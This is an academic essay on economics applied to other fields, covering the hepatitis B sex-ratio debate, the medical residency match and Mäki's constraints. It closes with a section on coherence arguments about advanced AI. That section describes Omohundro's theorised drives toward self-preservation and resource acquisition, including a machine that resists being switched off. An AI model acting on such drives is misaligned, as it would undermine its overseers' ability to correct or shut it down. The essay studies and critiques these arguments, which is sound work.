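One source was Alaska, where the government began to vaccinate the whole Native population in 1982. If the virus produces extra boys, the proportion of boys among Native children should have fallen as vaccinated women replaced carriers. Oster compared Native with white children in three censuses. Relative to white children, the proportion of boys among Native children did fall between 1980 and 2000, but by 3.4 percentage points, which was too much. If 10 percent of the mothers had been carriers, as she assumed,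 and carriers had 1.54 boys per girl, getting rid of the virus should have lowered the proportion by only about 1 point. With some 5,000 children in the comparison, a good part of the fall could have been chance.

She also compared 38 countries and found that those with more carriers had more boys among newborns. Hepatitis rates accounted for nearly 40 percent of the variation. Sub-Saharan Africa didn't seem to fit, because it has many carriers and relatively few boys. Oster suggested that Africa has a lower ratio for other reasons, and she found the expected relationship among 18 African countries. She also pointed to Chinese immigrants in the United States, whose young children included about 110 boys for every 100 girls. She found it hard to believe that these families practised infanticide.

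So Oster had several kinds of evidence, each imperfect, that all seemed to support the same conclusion. She was also careful about what they showed, saying that ultrasound and abortion must explain the recent rise in China's ratio and that, without hepatitis, parents who wanted sons might have discriminated more. The claim became popular before a journal published it. Robert Barro, an economist at Harvard, presented it to general readers in *The Case of Asia's "Missing Women"* (2005).

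### Firstborns

Monica Das Gupta, a demographer at the World Bank, had known such families for decades. *The Daughter Deficit* (Rosenberg, 2009) describes her fieldwork in the Indian state of Haryana in the late 1970s. Women with only daughters were desperate for a son and kept having children until they had one or two boys. Midwives earned less when they delivered a girl.

Das Gupta (2005) argued in *Explaining Asia's "Missing Women"* that whether girls go missing from a family depends on the children it already has. Girls without older sisters did about as well as boys, so the shortage came from families that already had a daughter. The pattern is clear in the Chinese figures for boys per 100 girls at birth that Lin and Luoh (2008) collected in *Can Hepatitis B Mothers Account for the Number of Missing Women?*.

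| Year | First child | Second child | Third or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 105.1 | 106.7 | 111.3 |
| 1989 | 105.2 | 121.0 | 124.3 |
| 2000 | 107.1 | 151.9 | 159.4 |

In another set of figures that Das Gupta used, there were 149 boys per 100 girls among second children if the first child was a girl, and 101 if the first was a boy.

China's sex ratio at birth was normal among firstborns, which is hard to explain if hepatitis B raised the overall ratio to about 110 boys per 100 girls. Oster reports that about 90 percent of infected infants become carriers, compared with under 10 percent of people infected as adults. A woman who is a carrier when she has her third child was therefore very probably a carrier when she had her first, so hepatitis B should have raised the ratio among firstborns too.

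Oster mentioned in her paper that others had found higher sex ratios among later-born children, but added that the pattern did not seem strong earlier in the century. In 2006 she replied to Das Gupta that evidence for a cultural explanation does not rule out a biological one. That is true, since discrimination could raise a ratio that was already naturally high, but the naturally high ratio would still show up among firstborns. To save the hypothesis, one would have to suppose, as Das Gupta put it, that women were especially prone to infection after bearing a daughter, or that the virus somehow produced daughters first and sons later.

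Population specialists had found the weakness in Oster's paper before the *Journal of Political Economy* published it in December 2005. Das Gupta's article came out that September. In November, an official of the United Nations Population Fund made the same objection in the Los Angeles Times article *Viral Theory on China Gender Gap*, citing near-normal ratios among firstborns and 152 boys per 100 girls among second children.

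### Three million births

Das Gupta's figures made the theory implausible, but they did not show which mothers were carriers. Ming-Jen Lin and Ming-Ching Luoh, economists in Taiwan, had records with that information. When Taiwan began vaccinating newborns in 1984, it gave extra protection to babies whose mothers were carriers, so it had to test every pregnant woman. The resulting databank recorded the mother's infection status during pregnancy and the baby's sex for about three million births between 1988 and 1999. Lin and Luoh could also link children of the same mother and work out their birth order.

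Mothers who carried the virus were at most 0.25 percentage points more likely to have a son. The earlier studies implied a difference about 35 times as large. If 15 percent of mothers were infected, the virus would raise the ratio at birth from 105 boys per 100 girls to 105.16, and would explain at most 1.8 percent of China's missing women. The effect of infection was no bigger for later births or for mothers with two daughters. But when a mother already had two daughters, her third child was about 2 percentage points more likely to be a boy whether or not she was infected, enough to raise the ratio from 105 to roughly 115.

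Parents in Taiwan were already using abortion to choose sons in these years, which could have hidden an effect of the virus. If non-carriers naturally had fewer sons and aborted more girls to make up for it, their share of sons would end up close to that of carriers. The gap between the two groups should then have narrowed as sex-selective abortion became easier, but Lin and Luoh found no such narrowing.

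It was still possible that only the father's infection mattered. Oster had suggested this with Baruch Blumberg, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the virus and had co-written several of the original studies. She then tested it with Gang Chen and others, using a liver cancer study in Haimen, in eastern China, whose participants had already been tested for hepatitis. Village officials reported the sex of the children of 67,511 participants, and the researchers checked a sample of the answers with the families.

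| | Boys among carriers' children | Boys among non-carriers' children |
|---|---|---|
| Fathers | 51.06% | 51.56% |
| Mothers | 51.58% | 51.43% |

In the working paper *Hepatitis B Does Not Explain Male-Biased Sex Ratios in China*, Oster and Chen (2008) tested Oster's best-known claim on new data and reported that it was wrong, which few researchers do. Oster, Chen and colleagues (2010) published the paper in a journal under the same title.

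Klasen (2008), in *Missing women in South Asia and China*, describes the problems found with Oster's other evidence. The comparison of countries depended heavily on South and East Asia, where families hid, neglected or killed some girls, so a high recorded sex ratio could have causes other than the virus. The medical studies had not included anyone from China or South Asia. Oster had ruled out infanticide among Chinese immigrants in the United States, but another economist found strong signs that they were using abortion to have sons.

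Researchers still disagree about whether the virus has a small effect. *HBeAg(+) and sex ratio of offspring* (2012) reexamined the Taiwanese births and found that the 5 percent of mothers in whom the virus was active had about 108 boys per 100 girls, compared with 106 for other mothers. Even if the virus causes the whole difference, it raises the overall ratio by only about 0.1 boys per 100 girls.

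Economists did much of the work of correcting the error, so this was not a victory of demographers over economists. Lin and Luoh published in the *American Economic Review* and, like Oster, relied mainly on regression. Ebenstein (2008), also an economist, found in Chinese census data that the interval before a birth tends to be longer for sons than for daughters. We would expect this if couples abort a girl and try again, although miscarriages of girls, which some medical researchers had blamed on hepatitis, could have a similar effect. But Das Gupta had told the economists where to look, and the Taiwanese health service had collected data suited to the question.

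### How new doctors find hospitals

Economists have done better with the match between new American doctors and the hospitals that train them. In the 1940s hospitals competed for medical students by hiring them earlier and earlier, sometimes two years before graduation, when nobody could tell how good a doctor the student would be. Medical schools responded by withholding information about students until an agreed date. Hospitals then made offers that expired within hours, so students had to answer before they knew what other offers they might get. In the early 1950s medical administrators set up a central clearinghouse. Students ranked hospitals, hospitals ranked students, and a fixed procedure used the rankings to assign students to hospitals.

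In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a theory of such procedures. They called an assignment *stable* if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to what they have. Where such a pair exists, the two have a reason to ignore the official result and make a private deal. Gale and Shapley proved that a stable assignment always exists by giving a method of finding one, called deferred acceptance:

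1. Every doctor applies to the hospital she likes best.
2. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to the number of its places, and rejects the others.
3. Every rejected doctor applies to the next hospital on her list. The hospital compares her with the doctors it is holding and again keeps the best, even if it has to reject someone it held before.
4. When no rejected doctor has anywhere left to apply, the provisional places become final.

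Suppose three doctors apply to three hospitals that have one place each. Ann and Bob both rank City first, Lake second and Hill third, while Cara ranks Lake first, City second and Hill third. City prefers Cara to Ann and Ann to Bob, Lake prefers Bob to Ann and Ann to Cara, and Hill will take anyone. Ann and Bob first apply to City, which keeps Ann, and Cara applies to Lake. Bob then applies to Lake, which prefers him to Cara and rejects her. Cara applies to City, which prefers her to Ann and rejects Ann. Lake turns Ann down because it has Bob, so she ends up at Hill. She would rather be at City or Lake, but both prefer the doctor they have.

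The general proof uses the same reasoning. If a doctor prefers some hospital to her own, she must have already applied there and been turned down for someone the hospital liked better. A hospital only replaces a doctor with one it prefers, so it still has no reason to take her back. The process must end because nobody applies to the same hospital twice.

The economist Alvin Roth showed in 1984 that the administrators' procedure was equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals making the offers. The administrators had arrived at it through trial and error a decade before Gale and Shapley. To see whether stability mattered outside the model, Roth compared the procedures that different regions of Britain had tried for placing new doctors. The stable ones he studied survived, and most of the unstable ones collapsed.

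In the mid-1990s American medical students complained that the match favoured hospitals. In the simple theory they were right, because every doctor gets the worst job she could have in any stable assignment when hospitals make the offers, and the best when doctors apply. The match's board asked Roth to design a new procedure. He worked with Elliott Peranson, a specialist in such systems who had long helped run the match.

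### Couples

Gale and Shapley assumed that each doctor ranks hospitals without caring where anybody else goes. This is a domain assumption in Musgrave's sense, and by the 1970s it was false for a growing number of doctors who had married classmates. The match's administrators first asked each couple to name a leading partner, placed that partner, and then tried to find the other a job nearby. Many couples preferred to find their own jobs outside the match, because they cared about the two jobs together and a superb job for one partner could leave the other with a terrible one. In the 1980s the match began to let couples rank pairs of jobs.

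This solved the couples' problem at the expense of the theorem. Suppose doctors A and B are a couple and S is single. Two hospitals have one place each. Hospital 1 prefers A to S, hospital 2 prefers S to B, and each would take any doctor on its list over leaving the place empty. The couple will accept only A at hospital 1 together with B at hospital 2. S would like hospital 1 best but would also take hospital 2. There are four assignments that the couple and S would not simply refuse:

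| Assignment | Who would break it |
|---|---|
| A at 1, B at 2, S without a job | S and hospital 2, which prefers S to B |
| S at 2, the couple without jobs | S and hospital 1, which has an empty place |
| S at 1, the couple without jobs | The couple and both hospitals, since 1 prefers A to S and 2 has an empty place |
| Nobody has a job | S and hospital 1 |

None of the assignments is stable. From the first one, the three doctors can make a series of moves that returns them to where they started. S takes B's place, so B's partner A leaves too. S then moves to hospital 1, which leaves hospital 2 empty, and the couple can return.

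The proof of Gale and Shapley's theorem fails at one step when doctors apply as couples. Hospital 1 rejected S because it had A, and in the simple model it would never regret this. But A and B are a couple, so hospital 1 loses A when hospital 2 rejects B, and it would then want S. Someone who did not know that doctors marry each other would not have found this problem by checking the algebra, however carefully.

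*The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999) describes Roth and Peranson's procedure, in which doctors apply for jobs and couples apply for pairs of jobs. If one partner loses a place, the other gives up hers, and the hospital she leaves can reconsider doctors it had turned down. The procedure deals with single doctors first and couples afterwards, and the computer checks for circles like the one above.

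No theorem guaranteed that the procedure would find a stable assignment, so Roth and Peranson tested it on the lists that doctors and hospitals had submitted in earlier years, with more than 20,000 applicants a year, about 4 percent of them in couples. It found a stable assignment every time. Having doctors apply, instead of having hospitals make offers, changed the result for only about one applicant in a thousand. The students had been right about the direction of the bias, but it affected very few of them. To find out why, Roth and Peranson simulated large markets without couples. A doctor can interview at only a few of the thousands of programmes, so hardly any doctors have more than one job they could hold in a stable assignment.

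The match first used the new procedure in 1998. In 2013 Fuhito Kojima, Parag Pathak and Roth proved that a stable assignment very probably exists in a model of large markets with relatively few couples. The small example above is correct, but two of its three doctors are a couple.

The redesign did what the board had asked, but some young doctors thought fair pay mattered more. In 2002 a group of them sued, claiming the match helped hospitals hold down pay, and two years later Congress protected the match from such lawsuits. A stable assignment doesn't settle whether pay is fair, because the procedure takes salaries as given.

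### Specialists' own mistakes

Critics of economics imperialism fear that newcomers destroy expertise, and defenders reply that specialists can spend decades defending a mistake. The hepatitis case gives some support to both. Researchers first noticed the extra sons in Greek families in 1972. Two later studies designed to check the finding confirmed it, but nobody tested it on a very large sample for over thirty years. Oster's mistake began with trusting medical specialists. Her bold claim based on their finding gave other people a reason to test it properly, and they did so within three years.

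For the same reason, telling newcomers to defer to specialists would not have helped much. Oster did defer to medical researchers on the effect of the virus. But demographers knew more about which families lacked daughters, and she would have needed to know that the demographers' evidence bore on the medical claim as well as the cultural one.

The administrators of the match also had a mixed record. They discovered a stable procedure before any mathematician had published one, but later made the mistake of asking couples to name a leading partner. Roth did not replace them or their knowledge. He shared the work with a specialist, as Utset recommended, whereas Coase had expected specialists to hold their ground by learning economists' techniques.

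Neither case shows what happens when specialists disappear. The economist Ebenstein found evidence of sex selection in a census, but he was adding to a consensus built on fertility surveys, fieldwork and earlier work with census data. If universities had stopped hiring people to do fieldwork in Haryana, no economist's results would have shown the loss for years. The loss might have become visible in 2005, when the quickest way to test Oster's theory was to look up the sex of firstborn children in tables that demographers had already published.

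## Standards for judging an expansion

Critics of economics imperialism can say that economists leave out too much, or that they neglect what specialists know. It is harder for them to explain why economists should stop at the edge of another department's subject. Scientists prize theories that explain many kinds of fact from a few premises, and gravity shows why. An apple near the ground accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared. In Newton's theory the pull weakens with the square of the distance, and the moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is. If the same force acts on both, the moon should accelerate towards the Earth at

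9.8 ÷ 60² ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared,

which is also the figure one gets from the size of the moon's orbit and the time it takes to go round.

William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science, called this kind of success *consilience*. He thought a theory was especially likely to be true when it explained facts that its inventors had not had in mind. Mäki reports that Whewell knew of no case in the history of science where a theory with such evidence had later proved false. Mäki thinks this was an exaggeration, but the argument suits economists well. They developed a theory of choice to explain markets and decades later used it to explain marriage and crime, so if Whewell was right, each successful expansion is a reason to believe the theory.

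But the moon's motion could have contradicted Newton's law of gravity, whereas evidence hardly ever counts against the assumption that people maximize utility. Becker himself told an interviewer that rationality "can be pretty flexible and the data are often limited", and Oliver Williamson, another Nobel laureate, called economics "so incredibly elastic". If a theory can be adjusted to fit almost any fact, fitting one more gives it little support.

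The history of science also counts against Whewell. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2010), in *Economics Imperialism and Solution Concepts in Political Science*, cite the philosopher Margaret Morrison's study of the great unifying theories of physics and biology, including Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. She found that scientists accepted these theories because of new experiments or convenient mathematics, not because of the unification itself. A broad theory can still be tested in more ways than a narrow one, which is an advantage if someone runs the tests.

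Mäki's three constraints apply to how economists, or anyone else, pursue unification.

### Shared causes

The equation of the harmonic oscillator fits electric circuits as well as springs. A weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k* obeys the first equation below, and the charge *q* in a simple circuit with a coil *L* and a capacitor *C* obeys the second:

*m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx* and *L* d²*q*/d*t*² = −*q*/*C*.

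A mass on a spring and a circuit with an inductor and a capacitor both oscillate, with periods of 2π√(*m*/*k*) and 2π√(*LC*). A student who has solved one equation has solved the other, but this doesn't show that the two systems share a physical cause. Mäki calls this derivational unification, which means deriving descriptions of many phenomena from a few premises, whether or not the phenomena share a cause. Newton achieved ontological unification by showing that the same force acts on a falling apple and the moon. Mäki's *ontological constraint* is that an expanding discipline should achieve ontological unification.

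The game theorist Robert Aumann thought it was enough for a theory to organize thoughts and observations usefully. Theorists, he wrote in 1985, "are not trying to get at the truth". He held that utility maximization is valid because it "pulls together most of economic theory", and that it doesn't have to describe individuals accurately. A rival idea is satisficing, in which people settle for an option that is good enough. Aumann found it attractive as a hypothesis but said it had few interesting consequences. By his standard, an economist could extend maximization to marriage without any evidence about how spouses make decisions.

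Friedman defended as-if assumptions, but in the same essay he wrote that scientists look behind diverse phenomena for "a more fundamental and relatively simple structure". Mäki reads this passage as realist, because a theorist who claims to have found such a structure can be wrong about it. An economist who follows this passage and says that addicts and coffee drinkers choose in the same way is making a factual claim about addicts and should provide evidence for it.

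Economists often have the derivation but do not yet know whether the causes are the same. Mäki advises suspending judgement in that case. He would call an expansion unjustified only if there were good reason to think no cause is shared.

Mäki and Marchionni applied the constraints to an ongoing dispute in *Is geographical economics imperializing economic geography?* Firms save money by producing on a large scale in one place, but have to ship their goods further. Paul Krugman and other economists showed that this trade-off can make firms cluster, and used it to explain the growth of cities, the concentration of industry in certain regions and differences in income between countries. Mäki and Marchionni think these economists really believed that one mechanism operated at all three scales, so they were at least attempting ontological unification. But by the economists' own account, the evidence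 was scarce and often failed to distinguish their explanation from others.

### How much the facts matter

Suppose that specialists can explain three classes of fact, F1, F2 and F3. If economists can explain these and also F4 and F5, their theory adds two classes without losing any. But if their theory explains only F2, F3, F4 and F5, it covers one more class than the specialists can explain but leaves out F1. Mäki's *pragmatic constraint* is that one should weigh the facts by their importance when comparing the theories. If F1 has a weight of 10 and each of the others a weight of 1, the specialists' total is 12 and the economists' is 4. To illustrate the constraint, Mäki contrasts a theory that explains toothbrushing and dishwashing with one that explains famines and revolutions.

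He thinks the second situation is common, because economists usually take on new facts without absorbing specialists' existing theories. In the dispute over geography, the economists could explain why industry clusters at all, but not why it clusters in one place rather than another, which is what many geographers wanted to know.

Mäki leaves open whether the researcher, her profession, her funders or the voters should choose the weights. This is a weakness, since each side can pick weights that favour it. However, the weights are needed only when people have to choose between the theories. A library can keep books on both, but a university with money for one post has to choose, and it should know that nobody will then be working on F1.

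### Weak tests and modest claims

An economist who tests a theory also has to assume many other things, for example that her data are accurate and that nothing else changed at the same time. If she needs ten such assumptions and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

There is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the researcher's assumptions is false. When her prediction fails, she can blame an assumption and keep the theory. When it succeeds, the success may be due to a faulty assumption, as it was when economists found that Canadians were rationally addicted to milk. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. It affects every science, but Mäki thinks it is particularly severe in economics because researchers can control so few of the assumptions.

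Mäki's *epistemological constraint* is that economists should claim no more than their tests support. He accepts that Becker begins every investigation by assuming rational behaviour. A researcher has to begin somewhere, and stubborn people sometimes find things that others would have missed. Mäki objects if the researcher forgets that her confidence came from her own commitment and treats it as evidence when she meets someone who began with a different assumption.

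### Competing with rivals and excluding them

Mäki uses a separate term, "Economics Imperialism*", for cases where economists present their theories and methods as superior and so exclude rivals from consideration. He would resist this under all circumstances. He has no such objection to economists who enter another discipline and argue with its researchers.

He doesn't think Lazear is a pure case of the bad kind, since Lazear believed that sociologists and anthropologists were better at noticing important questions. But he finds Lazear overconfident in saying that economists succeed where other social scientists fail. This criticism seems fair, because Lazear also admitted that economists' models sometimes "abstract away from the essence of the problem".

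The dispute over geography provides a plainer example. As Mäki and Marchionni report, Krugman wrote in 1995 that "to be taken seriously an idea has to be something you can model". He conceded that people might reach important insights without formal models, but said he couldn't think of any. If a geographer interviewed employers to find out why they stayed in a declining town, Krugman's rule would exclude her explanation before anyone had compared it with an economist's.

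Mäki later added a fourth constraint in *Scientific Imperialism* to deal with such behaviour. Under it, researchers who enter another field should defend their assumptions in open debate rather than rely on their discipline's prestige.

### Whether anyone can apply the constraints

Kuorikoski and Lehtinen think the ontological constraint is either too strict or too loose. Political scientists who use economists' methods have studied majority voting, where the following can happen:

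| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If two out of three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, every option loses to another by majority vote. This is true whether the voters calculated their interests or copied their parents, so political scientists would have to give up a sound result if they could use the model only where voters really were calculating. A weaker standard would require only that the new subject have the right structure, in this case people with rankings and a rule for combining them. But Kuorikoski and Lehtinen say that such a constraint is so flexible that it rules out nothing.

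In an earlier article, *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory*, Lehtinen and Kuorikoski argue that a false assumption may matter in one application and not in another, so critics have to show that a particular result depends on it. The ontological constraint can be applied in the same way. Economists should have to show that the causes are the same if their conclusion relies on those causes, but not otherwise. They would have to show this for the case against taxing smokers for their own good, but not for the voting result.

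The philosopher and economist John Davis raises a different objection in *Mäki on Economics Imperialism* (2010), which is that economists disagree with one another. Becker explained the division of housework by supposing that families make the most of each member's skills. In 1980 Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown explained it as the result of bargaining between husband and wife. If economists dispute how households work, none of them can easily claim to have found the true mechanism. Davis concludes that the constraints will probably never be met, which would make every expansion unjustified. He considers this too strong, because a better theory ought to replace a worse one wherever it comes from.

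He would therefore stop treating the constraints as fixed limits and study what he calls, borrowing Andrew Pickering's phrase, a "dialectic of resistance and accommodation". Researchers run into an obstacle, adjust their aims or borrow from neighbouring disciplines, and carry on. A historian who looked only at economists' expansion into other fields would miss what economists took from others. They took game theory from mathematics, and they long rejected laboratory experiments as a way of testing theories before many of them adopted the practice.

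Davis's history is probably a better guide than Mäki's constraints to how disciplines change. It is less useful to a dean deciding whether to replace a retiring geographer with an economist, and Davis admits that it would yield few general lessons. His argument against the constraints is also weaker than he claims, because economists' disagreement about households shows only that the question is unsettled, and one of them may still be right. Mäki grants that every actual expansion violates the constraints to some extent, so one has to judge whether the violations are small enough to ignore. People will dispute many of those judgements, but the constraints at least make clear what the dispute is about.

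### Three verdicts

Becker and Murphy had good reason to try the theory of rational addiction, but no one should judge its claim of a shared cause until someone finds out whether smokers keep to their plans. The theory leaves out broken resolutions, which matter a great deal to anyone who treats smokers. It does worst on the standard of modesty, because most of the researchers surveyed praised it despite the weak evidence.

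*Hepatitis B.* Oster's expansion was legitimate, although her conclusion was false. No constraint could have guaranteed that she was right, but she proposed a cause for an important fact and withdrew the claim when better data contradicted it.

The doctors' match is the best of the three. Davis (2016), in *Economics imperialism versus multidisciplinarity*, warns that economists who design such clearing houses build a world where people can take part only as the theory describes them, and then "discover" that the theory is true. As with the Black–Scholes formula, that is a reason to discount evidence from the redesigned match. But Roth had not designed the British procedures, and he and Peranson adapted the theory to couples.

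### A licence to try and a licence to displace

The philosopher John Dupré has criticized scientists for pushing a good idea far beyond the subject it was meant for, where it often explains little. Mäki answers that a rule against this would forbid the risks that scientists ought to take. Specialists may have a monopoly on their subject that only an outsider can break. He would let researchers try their theories anywhere, provided that they withdraw if the theories fail.

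This is a good argument for letting researchers apply a tool to another discipline's subject, publish the results and get a hearing. It is a poor argument for letting them take over the posts, journals or government advisory roles of the people already working there. An economist can quickly withdraw a mistaken paper, but a university that has closed its geography department may need decades to train new geographers. In the meantime, fewer people will be able to tell whether the economists have failed.

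Displacing a field's specialists should therefore require more than trying a tool there. To try a tool, a newcomer needs a mapping, some reason to think it fits and a willingness to test it. To displace specialists, she should also show that her theory has passed tests it could have failed, that it covers the facts that mattered most in their work, and that someone will keep collecting the data.

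The burden of proof should also depend on what the newcomer is trying to do. Amadae, in *Economics imperialism reconsidered*, follows the philosophers Steve Clarke and Adrian Walsh in placing it on whoever alleges that an expansion is bad. That is reasonable while the newcomer is only trying something out. If she wants to replace the specialists, the burden should be hers, because replacing them would remove the people best able to prove her wrong.

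Newcomers can displace specialists without anyone deciding that they should. According to Mäki and Marchionni, economists wrote all of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2009*, "Reshaping Economic Geography", drawing mostly on the theory of how firms cluster, and geographers complained that it ignored their work on power, ethnicity and the environment. The economists were justified in trying their theory on development policy, but the evidence for it was still too scarce to justify making them the only advisers.

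## Rational-choice theory in arguments about AI goals

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) applied economists' theory of choice to advanced AI systems that repeatedly improve their own design. Nobody had built such a system, so he had no specialists to displace. Nobody had the kind of data that discredited the hepatitis theory, or could object from experience that he had left something out.

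Omohundro asked whether anyone could predict what such machines would do. He answered that they would converge on a design from John von Neumann's "foundational work on microeconomics" and would then show four drives, towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagined a machine that likes to play both chess and checkers. It needs a way to weigh one game against the other, so he borrowed the utility function from economics.

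### Four axioms about gambles

Becker's parents knew what they were buying. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern dealt with choices between lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. An *expected-utility maximizer* is an agent that chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one consistent scale. They proved that one can describe an agent this way if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

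- *Completeness:* given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity:* if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence:* if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery with some chance of X to the same lottery with Y in place of X.
- *Continuity:* if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

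Suppose an AI system maintains a program. It would most like to repair the program, would next rather leave it alone, and would least like to wipe it. Give the repaired program a utility of 1 and the wiped one a utility of 0. If the system is indifferent between leaving the program alone and trying a repair that works 90 percent of the time and otherwise wipes everything, then leaving it alone has a utility of 0.9. One can now predict that the system will attempt a repair that works 95 percent of the time, since

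0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 > 0.9,

and that it will refuse one that works 85 percent of the time. There are infinitely many such gambles, and three numbers settle all of them. This is a large return on four axioms, but someone still has to give reasons for thinking that an AI system will satisfy them.

### Three taxi rides

Omohundro's reason was that a system that violates the axioms can lose resources for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and will pay $1 to move to a city it prefers. Starting in San Francisco, it pays $1 to go to Berkeley, another to go to San Jose, and a third to return to San Francisco. It has spent $3 to end up where it started, and its preferences would lead it to repeat the trip. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would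 have to assign San Francisco a higher number than San Jose, San Jose a higher number than Berkeley, and Berkeley a higher number than San Francisco.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, developed the argument. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he calls the three rides a *dominated strategy* because the agent could have done strictly better by staying at home.

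Yudkowsky's example of a hospital administrator is more persuasive, since few people have circular preferences about cities. The administrator can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that will save one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that will save three people. Suppose he cares only about the number of lives he saves. If he buys the transplant and then has no money for the machine, he could have saved two more people and kept $900,000 by buying the machine instead. To save as many people as his budget allows, he has to act as if a life had one price in dollars (leaving aside options too large for his budget). He may find such a price repellent and never think of a number. Yudkowsky says the argument concerns only what the administrator does, so this is an as-if claim like Friedman's.

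The philosopher Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, describes the resulting argument about AI as "surprisingly simple". In outline it runs:

1. An agent that does not act like an expected-utility maximizer will follow a dominated strategy in some situations.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act like expected-utility maximizers.

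Alignment researchers call this a *coherence argument*. It is attractive because it requires no knowledge of how anyone will build the system. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but argues that people couldn't spot the mistakes a much more intelligent machine still made, so they might as well treat it as consistent.

This conclusion led Omohundro to warn, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), that even systems with harmless goals could behave harmfully unless people designed them with care. He gave the reason in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013): "Most goals require physical and computational resources." A machine whose only goal is to win at chess can win more often with more computers, and it cannot win if someone switches it off.

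### A robot that twitches

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks the conclusion of the coherence argument is true but empty. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows that one can describe any behaviour whatever as maximizing expected utility. Take any agent, write *h* for everything that has happened so far and *a* for what the agent might do next, and define

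*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour could score higher. A robot that only twitches therefore maximizes its utility. Nobody can drain its money through a series of trades, and more computers would not raise its score.

The traveller between the three cities can be defended against the charge of irrationality in the same way. Perhaps it enjoys touring the Bay Area and paid $3 for the trip. The money pump shows a mistake only if the agent cares solely about where it ends up. In Shah's terms, its preferences must be over states of the world, meaning snapshots at a single time, and not over whole histories. Any observed behaviour is consistent with some set of preferences over histories. The axioms do rule out some behaviour if the agent has preferences only over states, but nobody has proved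 that an advanced AI would care only about states.

Economists cannot predict behavior by assuming only that people maximize something. To predict how families behave, they also had to assume what parents valued. Arguments about advanced AI have the same problem, but what the system values is in dispute.

Shah points out that Omohundro defined an artificial intelligence as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", and never tried to derive goals from the axioms. In Musgrave's terms, this is a domain assumption, so Omohundro's conclusions apply only to systems that fit the definition. An agent could in principle understand the world very well without using that understanding. Shah agrees that nobody would want to build such an agent, but this is a fact about engineers' preferences that no theorem implies.

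*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* agrees that Shah's reasoning is "technically sound" but argues that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. One plausible connection is simplicity. The utility function for the twitching robot just lists everything the robot does, so it explains nothing. "It wants to win at chess" is much shorter than a list of a chess program's moves and also predicts moves the program hasn't made yet. Shah himself says that an explicit utility function inside an agent must be fairly simple, and that simple ones usually produce goal-directed behaviour.

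Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's. She treats the arguments as describing a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A system that cares somewhat about outcomes, and sometimes undoes its own work, has a reason to become more consistent. This makes goal-directed behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. The twitching robot has no such reason, because twitching does not set back any outcome it cares about.

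The most useful reply is that training can favour systems that pursue outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a system attempt tasks and adjusts it towards whatever earned higher scores. If the scores depend on finishing the task, a system that travels in circles will score poorly, and training will tend to remove any preference it had for doing so. Developers now train their most capable systems partly in this way. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to pursue outcomes, and it supplies what Shah said was missing. But it is a claim about training, which people can test by looking at trained systems, and its strength does not depend on von Neumann's work in economics.

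### An egg and a wedding album

Shah accepted that an agent with preferences over outcomes should obey the axioms, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley does not accept even this. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examined the results cited for the first step of the argument and found that none of them establishes it.

| Result | What it establishes | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
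| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Agents that satisfy the four axioms, and no others, maximize expected utility | A link between the axioms and dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem | The same for other axioms, with the agent's probabilities derived from its preferences | The same link |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
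| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being dominated only if it maximizes expected utility | A reason to accept completeness and transitivity, which the theorem assumes |

The weak point is completeness, which requires more than taking one of two things on offer. Thornley distinguishes two ways of having no preference, and completeness allows only the first, indifference. Someone offered two jars that each hold ten dollars doesn't mind which she gets, and if you add a dollar to one jar, she takes that one. But someone offered a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album may be unable to choose, even if you add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. An agent that has one violates completeness, so it is not an expected-utility maximizer.

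Philosophers have tried to build a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose the agent owns the egg. It can swap the egg for the album, and then swap the album for the same egg with a scratch on it. It has no preference between the egg and the album, so it might make the first swap. It also has no preference between the album and the scratched egg, so it might make the second. It would then own a scratched egg when it could have kept a perfect one.

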